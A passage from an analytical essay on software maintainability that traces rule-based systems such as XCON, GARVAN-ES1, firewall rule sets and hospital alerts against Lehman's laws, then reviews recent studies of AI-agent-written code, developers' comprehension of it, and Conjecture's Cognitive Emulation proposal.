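The 150 rules in the fourth row are a fifth of the old rule base, and they had built up in about a year. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a rule base "convoluted" and harder for maintainers to understand, but that developers can hardly avoid working this way because experts reveal what they know only gradually. He expected XCON to need more than one rewrite. The rewrite was anti-regressive work in Lehman's sense, and its record is unusual in including both how long the work took and what it removed. McDermott did not test whether maintainers found the new version easier to change.

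By December 1980 XCON had grown again, to 850 rules. About 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave XCON new abilities, such as planning the floor layout and following a customer's special requirements. The programmers hardly had to change the old rules to handle special requirements. They added rules that fired at the right moment and altered the stored facts, and the ordinary rules then ran as before.

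McDermott reasonably took this as support for the claim that rule-based programs are easy to extend. But the old rules then had to work with facts that another group of rules might have changed, and a maintainer reading the old rules would not see this.

### Handing XCON over

Digital's staff found XCON harder to take over than to use. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, reports that XCON had about 750 rules when Carnegie Mellon delivered it in 1980. Digital's maintenance group needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before it could manage on its own. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules. Most of the group were engineers without AI expertise, and none knew the language the delivered version was written in.

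Learning the language explains only part of the delay. McDermott reports that new maintainers needed about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, after which they could correct and extend the rules in response to fault reports. Digital was also hiring for the group until December 1980, and the rewrite replaced the version it had first received. Polit adds that the maintainers had to learn how to get knowledge from experts as well as program it. The two accounts are compatible if learning to repair a reported fault takes a few months and learning to take responsibility for the whole system takes much longer.

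Digital later set up a programme to train people to maintain such systems. It consisted of a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship, so the company evidently did not expect newcomers to learn a rule base just by reading it. The handover also fits Naur's view of how programmers acquire the theory of a program, because the new group could work with the people who already had it.

### Growth to 6,200 rules

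Polit gives the size of XCON in about 1984 as 2,500 rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, put it at about 3,500 and report that developing the prototype into Digital's product had taken more than 50 person-years. They also explain what 2,500 of the added rules were for:

| Purpose | Share of added rules |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of XCON's knowledge | Just under 40% |
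| Minor refinements to improve its output | 10% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| A wider task, such as laying out cables | About 15% |

Roughly half of the new rules therefore improved how XCON did its original job, and the other half gave it more to do. By then it was configuring over 97 per cent of the orders for VAX-11 computers, the family it was first built for. Production rules were supposed to make XCON's knowledge easier to manage. Bobrow and colleagues report that maintenance was still expensive, but that the benefits were well worth the expense.

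*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Changing half of 6,200 rules each year means changing 3,100 a year, or about 12 every working day. If the changes were spread randomly across the rules, only one rule in eight would still be the same after three years, and a maintainer returning then would have to relearn nearly everything. The changes were probably less evenly spread, so some parts would have stayed familiar. Digital kept releasing new products, and even a perfectly organised rule base would have had to change to keep up with them, so a high rate of change is not in itself a sign of decay.

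Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, explains why the changes became harder, using a rule that adds a power supply to an order. The rule applies if a module is in a known position in the cabinet, there is room for a power supply, none is available yet, and the voltage and frequency are known. These conditions all describe the computer, but the rule also requires the program, XCON, to be at the stage of assigning a power supply. XCON's programmers used such conditions on the program's stage, called contexts, to make the rules fire in the right order.

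In an extract from one XCON run, the program entered the power-supply context six times in 200 cycles. Anyone who changed a rule for that context would have had to consider what the cabinet might look like each time.

Besides contexts, programmers had used various tricks over the years to force rules into a particular order, and their successors found it increasingly difficult to ensure a changed rule would still fire at the right time. Some rules also served more than one situation, so maintainers could not be sure what a rule had originally been for. Clancey had found the same uncertainty in MYCIN, but MYCIN had only a few hundred rules and he could ask the people who had written them.

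### The rewrite in RIME

Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. According to Neumann, RIME organised the rules in three ways:

- Programmers put all the rules for a subtask into one group, called a problem space.
- They could give each group a standard method. In one such method, the program proposes possible next steps, eliminates unsuitable ones, carries out a step, and then reviews the result.
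- They wrote rules from templates, which permitted only certain kinds of rule and so ruled out private tricks.

With the method in the second point, a maintainer who wanted XCON to stop using a certain power supply would know to look among the rules that eliminate options. In the old version, the condition that rejected a part could have been in almost any rule.

These changes are sensible and directly address the causes Neumann describes. But when Soloway and colleagues wrote their paper, Digital was still writing the new version, so they could assess only its potential to be easier to maintain. A year later, Neumann called RIME a partial remedy. To measure the benefit, Digital could have given the same product changes to two similar groups of maintainers, one working on each version, and compared their hours and mistakes. It would have had to repeat the comparison after a few years, because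 a newly rewritten program ought to be tidier than a seven-year-old one in any language.

XCON remained too large for one person to master after the reorganisation. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that Digital divided the rules into modules partly because the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. Each maintainer could then specialise. This is a practical way to keep a large system going, although someone still has to understand how the modules affect each other.

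Other researchers hoped to do without rule programmers. With one of their tools, SALT, a lift designer filled in a form stating, for instance, that two-speed doors need at least 6.5 inches of space, and SALT then produced the OPS5 rules. Yost (1992), in *TAQL*, writes that nobody had built a suitable tool of this kind for XCON's task, despite serious efforts. Perhaps the job of configuring Digital's computers was itself hard to describe, and a tidier rule base would have removed only some of the difficulty.

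### Thyroid tests and ripple-down rules

The computer scientist Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney had trouble with a rule base whose subject, unlike XCON's changing range of products, hardly changed. Their system, GARVAN-ES1, interpreted thyroid hormone tests for a hospital laboratory and went into routine use in the mid-1980s. Menzies (1999) recounts in *Knowledge maintenance* that Compton always found one more important change to make. Menzies concludes that a rule base may never reach a final form, even when its subject is stable.

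Individual rules in GARVAN-ES1 swelled as the group added exceptions. An invented example shows how this happens. A high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, usually means that the thyroid is underactive, so the first version of a rule might be:

IF TSH is high, THEN report an underactive thyroid.

A doctor then points out that the report is wrong for a patient who already takes thyroid hormone, whose dose is probably too low. The programmer adds "and the patient is not taking thyroid hormone". The report is also wrong for a patient recovering from a serious illness, which can raise TSH for a while, and for a newborn, in whom a high level is normal for a short time. After three corrections, the rule has four conditions. The programmer also has to check each new condition against all the patients the rule used to handle correctly, since it may exclude some of them.

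In *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition* (1990), Compton and Jansen argued that the cause was the way experts explain their conclusions. Experts seldom define a condition completely. They justify a conclusion about the case in front of them, usually by contrasting it with another possible conclusion. If a programmer turns this justification into a general rule, the rule will fail in cases the expert did not have in mind.

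Their solution, ripple-down rules, keeps each correction in its original context. Nobody edits the old rule. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert attaches a new rule to the one that gave the wrong answer, and the engine tries the new rule only when it has reached that point. The system also stores the case that led to each rule. The expert has to choose conditions that are true of the new case and false for the stored case, so that the old answer stays the same. In the example, the rules would become:

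1. IF TSH is high, THEN report an underactive thyroid.
   - EXCEPT IF the patient takes thyroid hormone, THEN report that the dose may be too low.
2. IF TSH is low, THEN report an overactive thyroid.
   - EXCEPT IF the patient takes thyroid hormone, THEN report that the dose may be too high.

An expert can add the exception to rule 1 without affecting patients with low TSH, because the engine will never try it on them. This removes most of the interactions between rules that made XCON difficult to change.

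The drawback is that people may have to enter the same knowledge several times. Suppose the laboratory learns that it should repeat any abnormal result by another method, because an antibody in some patients' blood distorts the test. This fact applies to both rules and both exceptions, so the expert would have to add it in four places, probably on four separate occasions as patients of each kind turned up. The system would keep giving wrong reports wherever the fact was still missing. If the laboratory later bought a test that the antibody did not affect, somebody would have to find all four copies.

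Compton's group later used the method in PEIRS, which interpreted a wider range of pathology tests at a Sydney hospital. The group reported that PEIRS grew to about 2,000 rules and that a pathologist could add a rule in a few minutes without a programmer. This is good evidence that an expert can keep extending a ripple-down rule base. But the pathologist needed to understand only the case, the rule that had gone wrong and the stored example, so the short times aren't evidence that anyone understood the whole system.

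### Firewalls and hospital alerts

The records of XCON and GARVAN-ES1 come mostly from people who worked on them, but researchers have measured many firewall rule bases at once. A firewall controls which data may pass between networks, often by checking a list of rules in order and applying the first one that matches. A broad rule near the top can therefore prevent a narrower rule further down from ever taking effect.

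In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Avishai Wool examined the rule sets of 37 corporate firewalls for 12 kinds of serious error. He measured the complexity of each set as

*RC* = *R* + *O* + *I*(*I* − 1)/2,

where *R* is the number of rules, *O* the number of network objects (the named computers and groups of computers to which the rules refer), and *I* the number of network connections on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of connections between which data could pass. A firewall with 100 rules, 200 objects and 4 connections scores 306, and with 12 connections it would score 366.

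Firewalls with higher complexity scores tended to have more errors. Wool repeated the study in 2010 with a larger sample that included a second manufacturer. He again found that firewalls were poorly configured and that errors rose with complexity. Unlike XCON's maintainers, he could check each rule set against a fixed list of mistakes, so the result does not depend on impressions of how difficult the rules were.

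But his measure mostly reflects size, and a longer list gives administrators more chances to make a mistake even if each rule is just as easy to write. He also compared different firewalls rather than following any of them over the years. His results suggest that letting a rule set grow is risky, but they cannot show that a rule set gets worse with age.

Many hospitals use rules to remind doctors of tests or warn them about drugs, and these alerts can fail even when the rules remain short and clear. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Adam Wright and colleagues (no connection with the AT&T team) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One rule reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. Although the rule's text had not changed, it stopped working for those patients after someone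 changed the drug's internal code in another system, and nobody noticed for years.

Another alert, for testing children for lead, stopped when somebody accidentally edited its rule. In the other two failures, a software upgrade set off many false alerts, and a fault in an outside list of drugs led the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin for patients who already took one. Doctors are likely to complain about false alerts, but a missing reminder is much harder to notice because they do not know that they should have received it.

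Adam Wright's team also surveyed chief medical information officers at other hospitals. Of those who replied, 93 per cent had experienced at least one such failure, and two-thirds had them at least once a year. The survey was small, and people who had experienced failures may have been more likely to reply, which would make the figures too high, but failures that nobody noticed would make them too low.

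A maintainer who understood the amiodarone rule itself could not have predicted its failure without also knowing that it depended on a code in a system run by other people. Legal rule bases also depend on outsiders. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, explain that lawmakers amend and repeal laws at irregular and unpredictable times, and that the resulting maintenance problems have limited the practical use of these systems.

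### Rule bases that stayed manageable

Researchers are more likely to study rule bases that cause trouble than ones that are easy to maintain. Several accounts of XCON's problems also come from people who were proposing alternatives. Neumann was helping to develop a different kind of configuration tool, and Yen and colleagues used XCON to explain why they had built CLASP. The accounts are also not all independent of one another. Wright and colleagues cite a 1988 publication by Bachant, who also co-wrote the 1987 paper, for the estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year.

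Some reports describe success, but they usually come from the systems' builders. Wright and colleagues describe PROSE, which they built at AT&T to configure telephone equipment. Some of its products changed nearly as fast as Digital's. PROSE stored its product knowledge mainly as descriptions of a valid product. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots shared by two kinds of circuit pack, so the number of packs of the first kind can be at most seven minus the number of the second. This limit holds at every stage of the configuration, so a maintainer does not have to know when the program will use it.

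The language also checked new descriptions for contradictions, and product experts could read most of them with a little help. The experts also attended code reviews, where they often corrected the developers' misunderstandings. Wright and colleagues credit this design with making PROSE easy to maintain, which is plausible because it avoids the firing-order problems that XCON had. However, they wrote in 1993, when the system was fairly new, and McDermott had been similarly pleased with XCON when it was two years old. Wright and colleagues also give no figures for maintenance time.

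PROSE and PEIRS suggest that a rule base need not become as hard to change as XCON did. Both limit how far the effect of a new rule can spread. PROSE uses statements that do not depend on order, and PEIRS confines each correction to a single branch. PEIRS had also reached a substantial size, so its record is the stronger evidence.

### How well Lehman's laws fit

Lehman intended his laws for E-type programs, and all of these rule bases belong to that class because they serve activities in a changing world. The records support some of the laws much better than others:

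| Law | Evidence from these rule bases | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Continuing change | About half of XCON's rules changed each year, and GARVAN-ES1 always needed another correction | Strong |
| 2. Increasing complexity | XCON became harder to change, and its first rewrite removed 150 superfluous rules | Good for XCON, little evidence elsewhere |
| 3. Self-regulation | No regular series of measurements | Unknown |
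| 4. Conservation of organisational stability | A total for staff effort on XCON, but no yearly figures | Unknown |
| 5. Conservation of familiarity | Rule counts for XCON at irregular dates | Unknown |
| 6. Continuing growth | XCON grew from 250 rules to 6,200, partly to do new jobs | Strong for XCON |
| 7. Declining quality | Hospital alerts failed when nobody adapted them, while XCON performed well with heavy maintenance | Good, but few cases |
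| 8. Feedback system | Users' reactions to XCON led to new features and further requests | Consistent, but the law is vague |

XCON's factory users illustrate the eighth law. McDermott had designed the program to add any missing parts to an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 he learned that the factory staff did not want this. When an order was incomplete, they assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. He changed XCON to produce a second plan without the additions. The staff then asked for a way to handle large orders with special requirements, which took another 100 rules.

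XCON does not support the fifth law in its later form, in which average growth per release tends to decline. The published rule counts rise from 850 at the end of 1980 to 2,500 in about 1984 and 6,200 in 1987, so growth sped up. But the figures may have been out of date when they were published, and Digital may have put more people on the job. The growth of Linux is hard to interpret for the same reason.

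The second law matters most here, and the evidence from XCON's later years is ambiguous. Its component database had 420 entries in September 1979, and Neumann puts it at about 20,000 parts in 1988. The rules may have become harder to change because they were tangled, because the job had become much bigger, or both. Nobody published a yearly measure of the rules' structure that could separate these causes.

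The 1980 rewrite is better evidence, though it is a single case from early in XCON's history. The new version did everything the old one had done and slightly more, with a third fewer rules. About 50 of the rules disappeared because of OPS5, and another 100 had come from a mistaken assumption about how the program would work. The remaining 150 were redundant or needlessly complicated and had accumulated while a small team, led by the program's original author, added knowledge as fast as experts could supply it.

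## Comparing code written by people with code written by AI agents

People wrote almost all the programs in the studies discussed so far, so those studies cannot show whether human authorship itself makes a program easier to maintain. Researchers can test this using AI coding agents, which are language models that can read a program's files, edit them and run tests without a person directing each step. They can give a person and an agent the same task and see whose code causes more trouble later, or compare projects before and after the adoption of AI tools.

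### Projects that adopted AI tools

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt Cursor.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because most programs grow over time anyway. The researchers instead used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured the change in the projects that adopted the tool, measured the change over the same months in the similar projects, and subtracted one from the other. Here is an invented example:

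| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total complexity, projects with the tool | 1,000 | 1,500 | +500 |
| Total complexity, projects without it | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| Lines of code, projects with the tool | 10,000 | 15,000 | +5,000 |
| Lines of code, projects without it | 10,000 | 11,000 | +1,000 |

The estimated effect of the tool is 500 − 100 = 400 points of complexity. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had adopted the tool. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before adoption.

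The main confounder in this research, as in the release histories, is the amount of code, because total complexity rises with it no matter who writes the code. In the example, both groups have one point of complexity for every ten lines, before and after, so the tool only made people write faster. The tool did add the 400 points, but they do not mean that AI-written code is more tangled than human code.

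Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Total cognitive complexity rose by about 42 per cent and warnings from an automatic code checker by 30 per cent, and both stayed high. Cognitive complexity resembles cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nested branches. In another model by He and colleagues, which followed the size of each program from month to month, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only about 9 per cent.

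Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from growth in the amount of code. The 9 per cent is a rough figure, because the second model also holds the previous month's complexity constant, so it may miss complexity that builds up slowly, and the first model already partly adjusted for size. Developers in both groups could also have been using other AI tools, so this was not a clean comparison between people and AI.

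In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used the same method on projects that had begun to receive whole changes from agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They separated projects with no earlier sign of AI tools from those already using an AI editor.

| | No earlier AI tool | Already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 401 | 117 |
| Similar projects for comparison | 606 | 73 |
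| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Checker warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Total complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the right-hand column, complexity rose even though developers were not adding code any faster. The agents' code may have been more complex line for line. But complexity in these projects was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first change from an agent, so something else was probably raising it too. With only 73 projects for comparison, this is weak evidence that agents write more complex code.

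### The same later task on human code and agent code

Researchers can keep volume from confounding the comparison by fixing the task. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) started from 1,377 real programming problems in four benchmarks (standard collections of tasks with tests). For each problem, they removed the bodies of the functions involved and asked an agent to write them again. They kept the cases in which the agent's functions passed the existing tests, as the human originals did. An agent then tried to solve the same follow-on problem in both versions of the program.

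The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark with long changes across several files. Averaged over the models, the success rate fell by about 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Some individual results are fragile. One benchmark had only 16 tasks in common across the models, so Claude's gain of 6 points there comes from a single task.

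Patel and colleagues also looked at the cases where an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. The length and complexity of the rewritten functions did not help predict which version the agent would fail on. The clearest sign in the code was whether the two versions handled errors or invalid input differently. For example, a human function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. When a rewrite had changed this behaviour, the odds that an agent would succeed only on the human version were 1.8 times as high. However, the full statistical model explained only a small part of the variation, and the differences had been classified by another language model.

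Two features of the design may bias the comparison against the agents. The tests for the follow-on problem came from the original project, so passing them may require errors to behave as they did in the human code. An agent's version could fail such a test without being any harder to change. The researchers also had to discard cases in which the agent's rewritten functions already solved the follow-on problem, which removed some of the agents' successes.

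In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues separated two ways an agent's earlier work can cause trouble. The code may pass its tests but be hard to build on, which they call code debt, or it may be wrong, so that the next agent inherits failing tests.

Researchers built 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each run with both GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' version of the earlier changes and once from their own. This gave 1,996 pairs of results. The rate at which agents solved the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The table groups the pairs by the state of the agents' earlier code. It counts a result as a success only if the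 new tests and all the earlier ones pass.

| Agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9 per cent is low partly by definition, because the agent would have had to repair old failures that nobody had asked it to fix. But even the new task alone was 7.6 points harder in these cases. In 28 per cent of them, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, so the next agent's difficulty came from missing work rather than tangled code.

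The agent's code was as good a starting point as the developers' code where it passed all the earlier tests. After the researchers removed tasks that the agent had solved in advance, its code was 2.7 points ahead, with a margin of error from −0.5 to +6.1. This is good evidence against large code debt after one or two changes. However, the programs were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' median change was 17 lines. The comparison would not show the kind of decay that took years to appear in the telephone switching software.

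Patel and colleagues found a penalty in code that passed its tests, but Pan and colleagues did not, perhaps partly because their October study used newer models. The choice of model matters, since GPT-5 showed little or no penalty on three of the four benchmarks while GLM 4.7 did worse on all of them. The tasks also differed. Patel and colleagues had agents rewrite functions closely connected with the follow-on problem, whereas 55 of the 200 later changes in the study by Pan and colleagues did not depend on the earlier ones. Differences in testing may also have contributed, because the existing tests used by Patel and colleagues evidently missed some differences in error handling. Repeating their study with newer models would show how much of the penalty remains.

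*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, September 2026) sets out the design and hypotheses for a much larger comparison, but has no results yet. The researchers plan to have GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5 solve problems that human developers fixed before 2021, drawn from a dataset of 628,000, and then compare the technical debt in the two sets of fixes. The cut-off date ensures that people wrote the original fixes, but the models may have seen them during training, which could make their code more like human code. To estimate how debt builds up over releases, the researchers plan to add together the differences from separate fixes, so no agent will build on its own earlier code.

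### Long sequences of changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own earlier decisions. An agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it in several stages, without knowing what will come next. It keeps the code but not the earlier conversation, so at each later stage it is like a maintainer who has inherited a program without notes. The test has 36 problems with 196 stages in total.

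The researchers measured how far complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions, which they call structural erosion. They gave each function a weight,

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and calculated the share of the total weight in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, the limit McCabe had suggested. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4 each. The large function weighs 16 × 10 = 160 and the small ones 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 160 / 240, or 0.67. Because this is a share, it does not automatically rise when the program gets longer.

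Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code across 15 models, compared with 0.34 in 473 Python projects written mostly by people. Erosion increased over time in 77 per cent of the agents' attempts and 53 per cent of the human projects. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The share of duplicated or needlessly wordy lines was also more than twice as high in the agents' code as in the human projects.

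However, the human projects were not written for the same tasks as the agents' code. Many were mature and popular, and a program that people have kept using and improving is likely to be tidier than a first attempt. Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that erosion grows about five times faster per step in agents' code, but each agent step adds a whole set of features, while a human step is a single commit that might change one line.

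When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. The share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. Of the three models given this instruction, only GPT-5.4 produced code that became tidier from the first stage to the last. These results fit Lehman's view that complexity depends on whether somebody works to control it, although an instruction at the start was mostly not enough to stop the decay.

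OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of their models that these studies tested, so the low pass rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The comparison of erosion may also be out of date, since code from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 already had much less erosion than code from the other models tested.

### How well people understand the code they accept

In these experiments agents did all the later work, so the results do not show whether people can maintain agents' code. Patel and colleagues left people out because including them would have meant recruiting many developers. One of the few studies to include people is a controlled experiment by Borg and others, cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Developers extended code that other people had written with AI assistants, and the experimenters found no maintainability penalty. This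 is encouraging, but a person who writes code with an assistant may correct problems that an agent working alone would leave in place.

He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer by using AI. (A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program.) The company reached the target after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were released during this period.

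The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not increase, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But that is weak evidence of how well people understand the code. Because people review a smaller share of changes, fewer people at this company probably know any given change.

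The benefit was also much smaller in older repositories. After adopting AI, developers produced about 44 per cent more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12 per cent more in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. Older programs may be harder for AI tools to change, as they are for people, but the newer repositories used more modern technology, which might also explain the difference.

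It is not clear that reviewers generally pay less attention to AI-written changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects at 224 organisations with AI projects. The share of changes that people reviewed was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

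Experiments on comprehension give more direct evidence. In a study by Oertel and colleagues, participants found fewer planted errors in code they had written with a chatbot than in code they had written alone. Writing with the chatbot took about 14 and a half minutes on average instead of nearly 25, and checking the code for errors later took only half a minute longer, so the chatbot saved time overall on this small task. Participants who used more of the model's code, and who copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error.

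The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that often needed correction. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model could reduce people's understanding by giving them less reason to work on the code themselves, or increase it by producing code closer to what they expected.

They also summarise several other recent experiments, whose results differ:

| Researchers | People | Result |
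|---|---|---|
| Balepur and others | 54 students | Those who built a website with a coding agent knew much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Those who learned a new code library with AI help scored lower on a later quiz |
| Alakmeh and others | 21 people | No major difference in comprehension with or without AI |

The amount of work people delegate probably explains part of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin found especially low scores among developers who had the AI write the code. The samples are also small, and an experiment with 21 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

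People can complete a task without understanding the code around it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), participants extended an existing program with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They performed better with Copilot but understood the program no better. One participant's code passed all 13 tests, but the participant scored only 5 out of 13 on questions about the program, and said the task had come down to copying and pasting the first solution, which was correct.

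Problems with AI-written code may appear only when somebody has to change it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), which draws on student diaries, describes students who accepted code from ChatGPT in one phase of a project without knowing why it worked. Some got stuck when they had to modify it in a later phase. The diaries do not show how often students would have had the same difficulty with a classmate's code.

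Comparing how well people understand human and AI code that is equally new to them matters most for old programs, because a maintainer who inherits one has usually written none of it. Oertel and colleagues included three unseen solutions in their experiment, one from a published library and two generated by a language model, but they did not make this comparison. The paired programs that Patel and colleagues created would suit such a test. Newcomers could receive either the human's or the agent's version, without knowing which, and take the same test of whole-system understanding.

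## Arguments from human authorship to human understanding

Even if newcomers understood human code better than an agent's code, they might not understand either well. Some AI researchers have hoped for more than a relative advantage, expecting that a system would be understandable if people wrote down its knowledge in small, readable pieces. Builders of expert systems (programs meant to match a human specialist, usually with rules) held this hope in the 1970s and 1980s. A related hope appeared in a 2023 proposal for making AI safer.

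### What rules were supposed to offer

In *Rule-Based Systems* (1985), Frederick Hayes-Roth of the expert-systems company Teknowledge wrote that rule-based systems contain practical human know-how and become more capable as their rule bases grow. He added that they can explain a conclusion by retracing the rules that led to it and putting each one into ordinary language.

The Poplog teaching text *Production Systems Are Modular* makes the usual case for modularity, describing rules as "independent, self-contained chunks of knowledge". By contrast, removing a procedure from an ordinary program may make the whole program fail.

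Bobrow and colleagues saw another advantage in knowledge-based systems. An ordinary payroll program contains a good deal of knowledge about tax, but its programmers decide in advance how it will use that knowledge. With a knowledge-based payroll system, an employee might also ask how much tax two more deductions would save.

All of this is useful, but a system can explain each of its conclusions even if nobody understands the whole system. In the shop with three discount rules, the system could truthfully explain that a student got 10 per cent off because the student rule fired last, but the explanation would leave out that the result depended on what the clerk typed in first.

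Some researchers at the time questioned whether rules are convenient to modify. Bottaci (1985) examined this claim in *The Modifiability of Rule-Based Expert Systems* and began by precisely defining a convenient modification.

### Cognitive emulation

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the London startup Conjecture, set out the newer proposal in *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023. They object that AI developers gain new abilities by training ever larger neural networks without knowing how those networks work. They call computation that nobody understands "Magic", and want developers to use as little of it as possible and to keep track of where it is. They propose building a system that reasons as people do and is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Its builders could then be confident that its abilities stayed within roughly human limits.

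Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes a slightly more practical approach, in which developers would break human reasoning into explicit steps, build a module for each, and use language models sparingly. Users could see how the system worked and edit it. For example, a company automating expenses claims might use one language model to read the receipt, a few lines of ordinary code to compare the amount with the limit, and another model to draft the reply. A person could check what each module passed to the next.

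Leahy and Alfour would accept parts that people did not write. They say in a footnote that a step may be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as its output is what a human mind would logically produce and nothing unexpected happens in the background. In another footnote, they contrast their idea with uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's brain into a computer. People might trust an upload because they trusted the copying process, even though the result would be a black box. Leahy and Alfour want the finished system itself to be understandable. This is nearly the opposite of an argument from authorship, which infers from how people made a system that they understand it.

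*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) is even clearer that people can write things nobody understands. It retells a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database program, which has millions of lines of code and thousands of settings that interact in undocumented ways. In this account, nobody knows how it all works, and a programmer who changes a single line has to run millions of tests, which takes days, and then deal with thousands that fail. The story is second-hand, from an internet forum, but Leahy and Alfour accept it and say that such software is common.

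Leahy and Alfour call the general problem "software senescence". As developers add abilities to a program, it becomes more complex and brittle until they can hardly change it, unless they understand and manage its complexity very well. This is close to Lehman's second law, which has a similar exception. Leahy and Alfour also write that adding more and more simple features almost always produces a complex system.

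Leahy and Alfour have seen this happen in Voyager, a system of the kind they recommend, which used the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote small programs called skills, and later skills could reuse earlier ones. Leahy and Alfour like this design because people can read the skills and measure their complexity. They add that people could also write the skills themselves, so human authorship is optional. But they noticed that Voyager began with sensible skills such as "craftChest" and ended up with ones like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A collection of such special cases would be hard to follow even if each skill were short and clear.

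In March 2023, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) asked in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* for examples of past work that showed how to build powerful systems people can understand. Leahy replied that Conjecture planned to answer such questions in a later post. The roadmap contains a partial answer, a list of software ideas that have lasted for decades, including the relational model, a mathematical theory of how to store and retrieve data in tables.

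The relational model is a clear idea that people can learn, and Oracle's database uses it. Users can therefore understand very well what the program does while its programmers struggle to understand how it does it. Knowing the model helps people use the database, but not change it.

Leahy and Alfour report no test of whether people can predict what a cognitive emulation system will do, and they describe the later stages of their plan as speculative. Leahy has since become US executive director of the advocacy group ControlAI and now focuses on policy, according to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*.

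### The inference

Few people have spelled out the whole argument from authorship. A fair reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody who understood it wrote each part of the system.
2. The parts keep their meaning when people combine them.
3. People keep that understanding, or can recover it from the text.
4. Therefore people understand the whole system.

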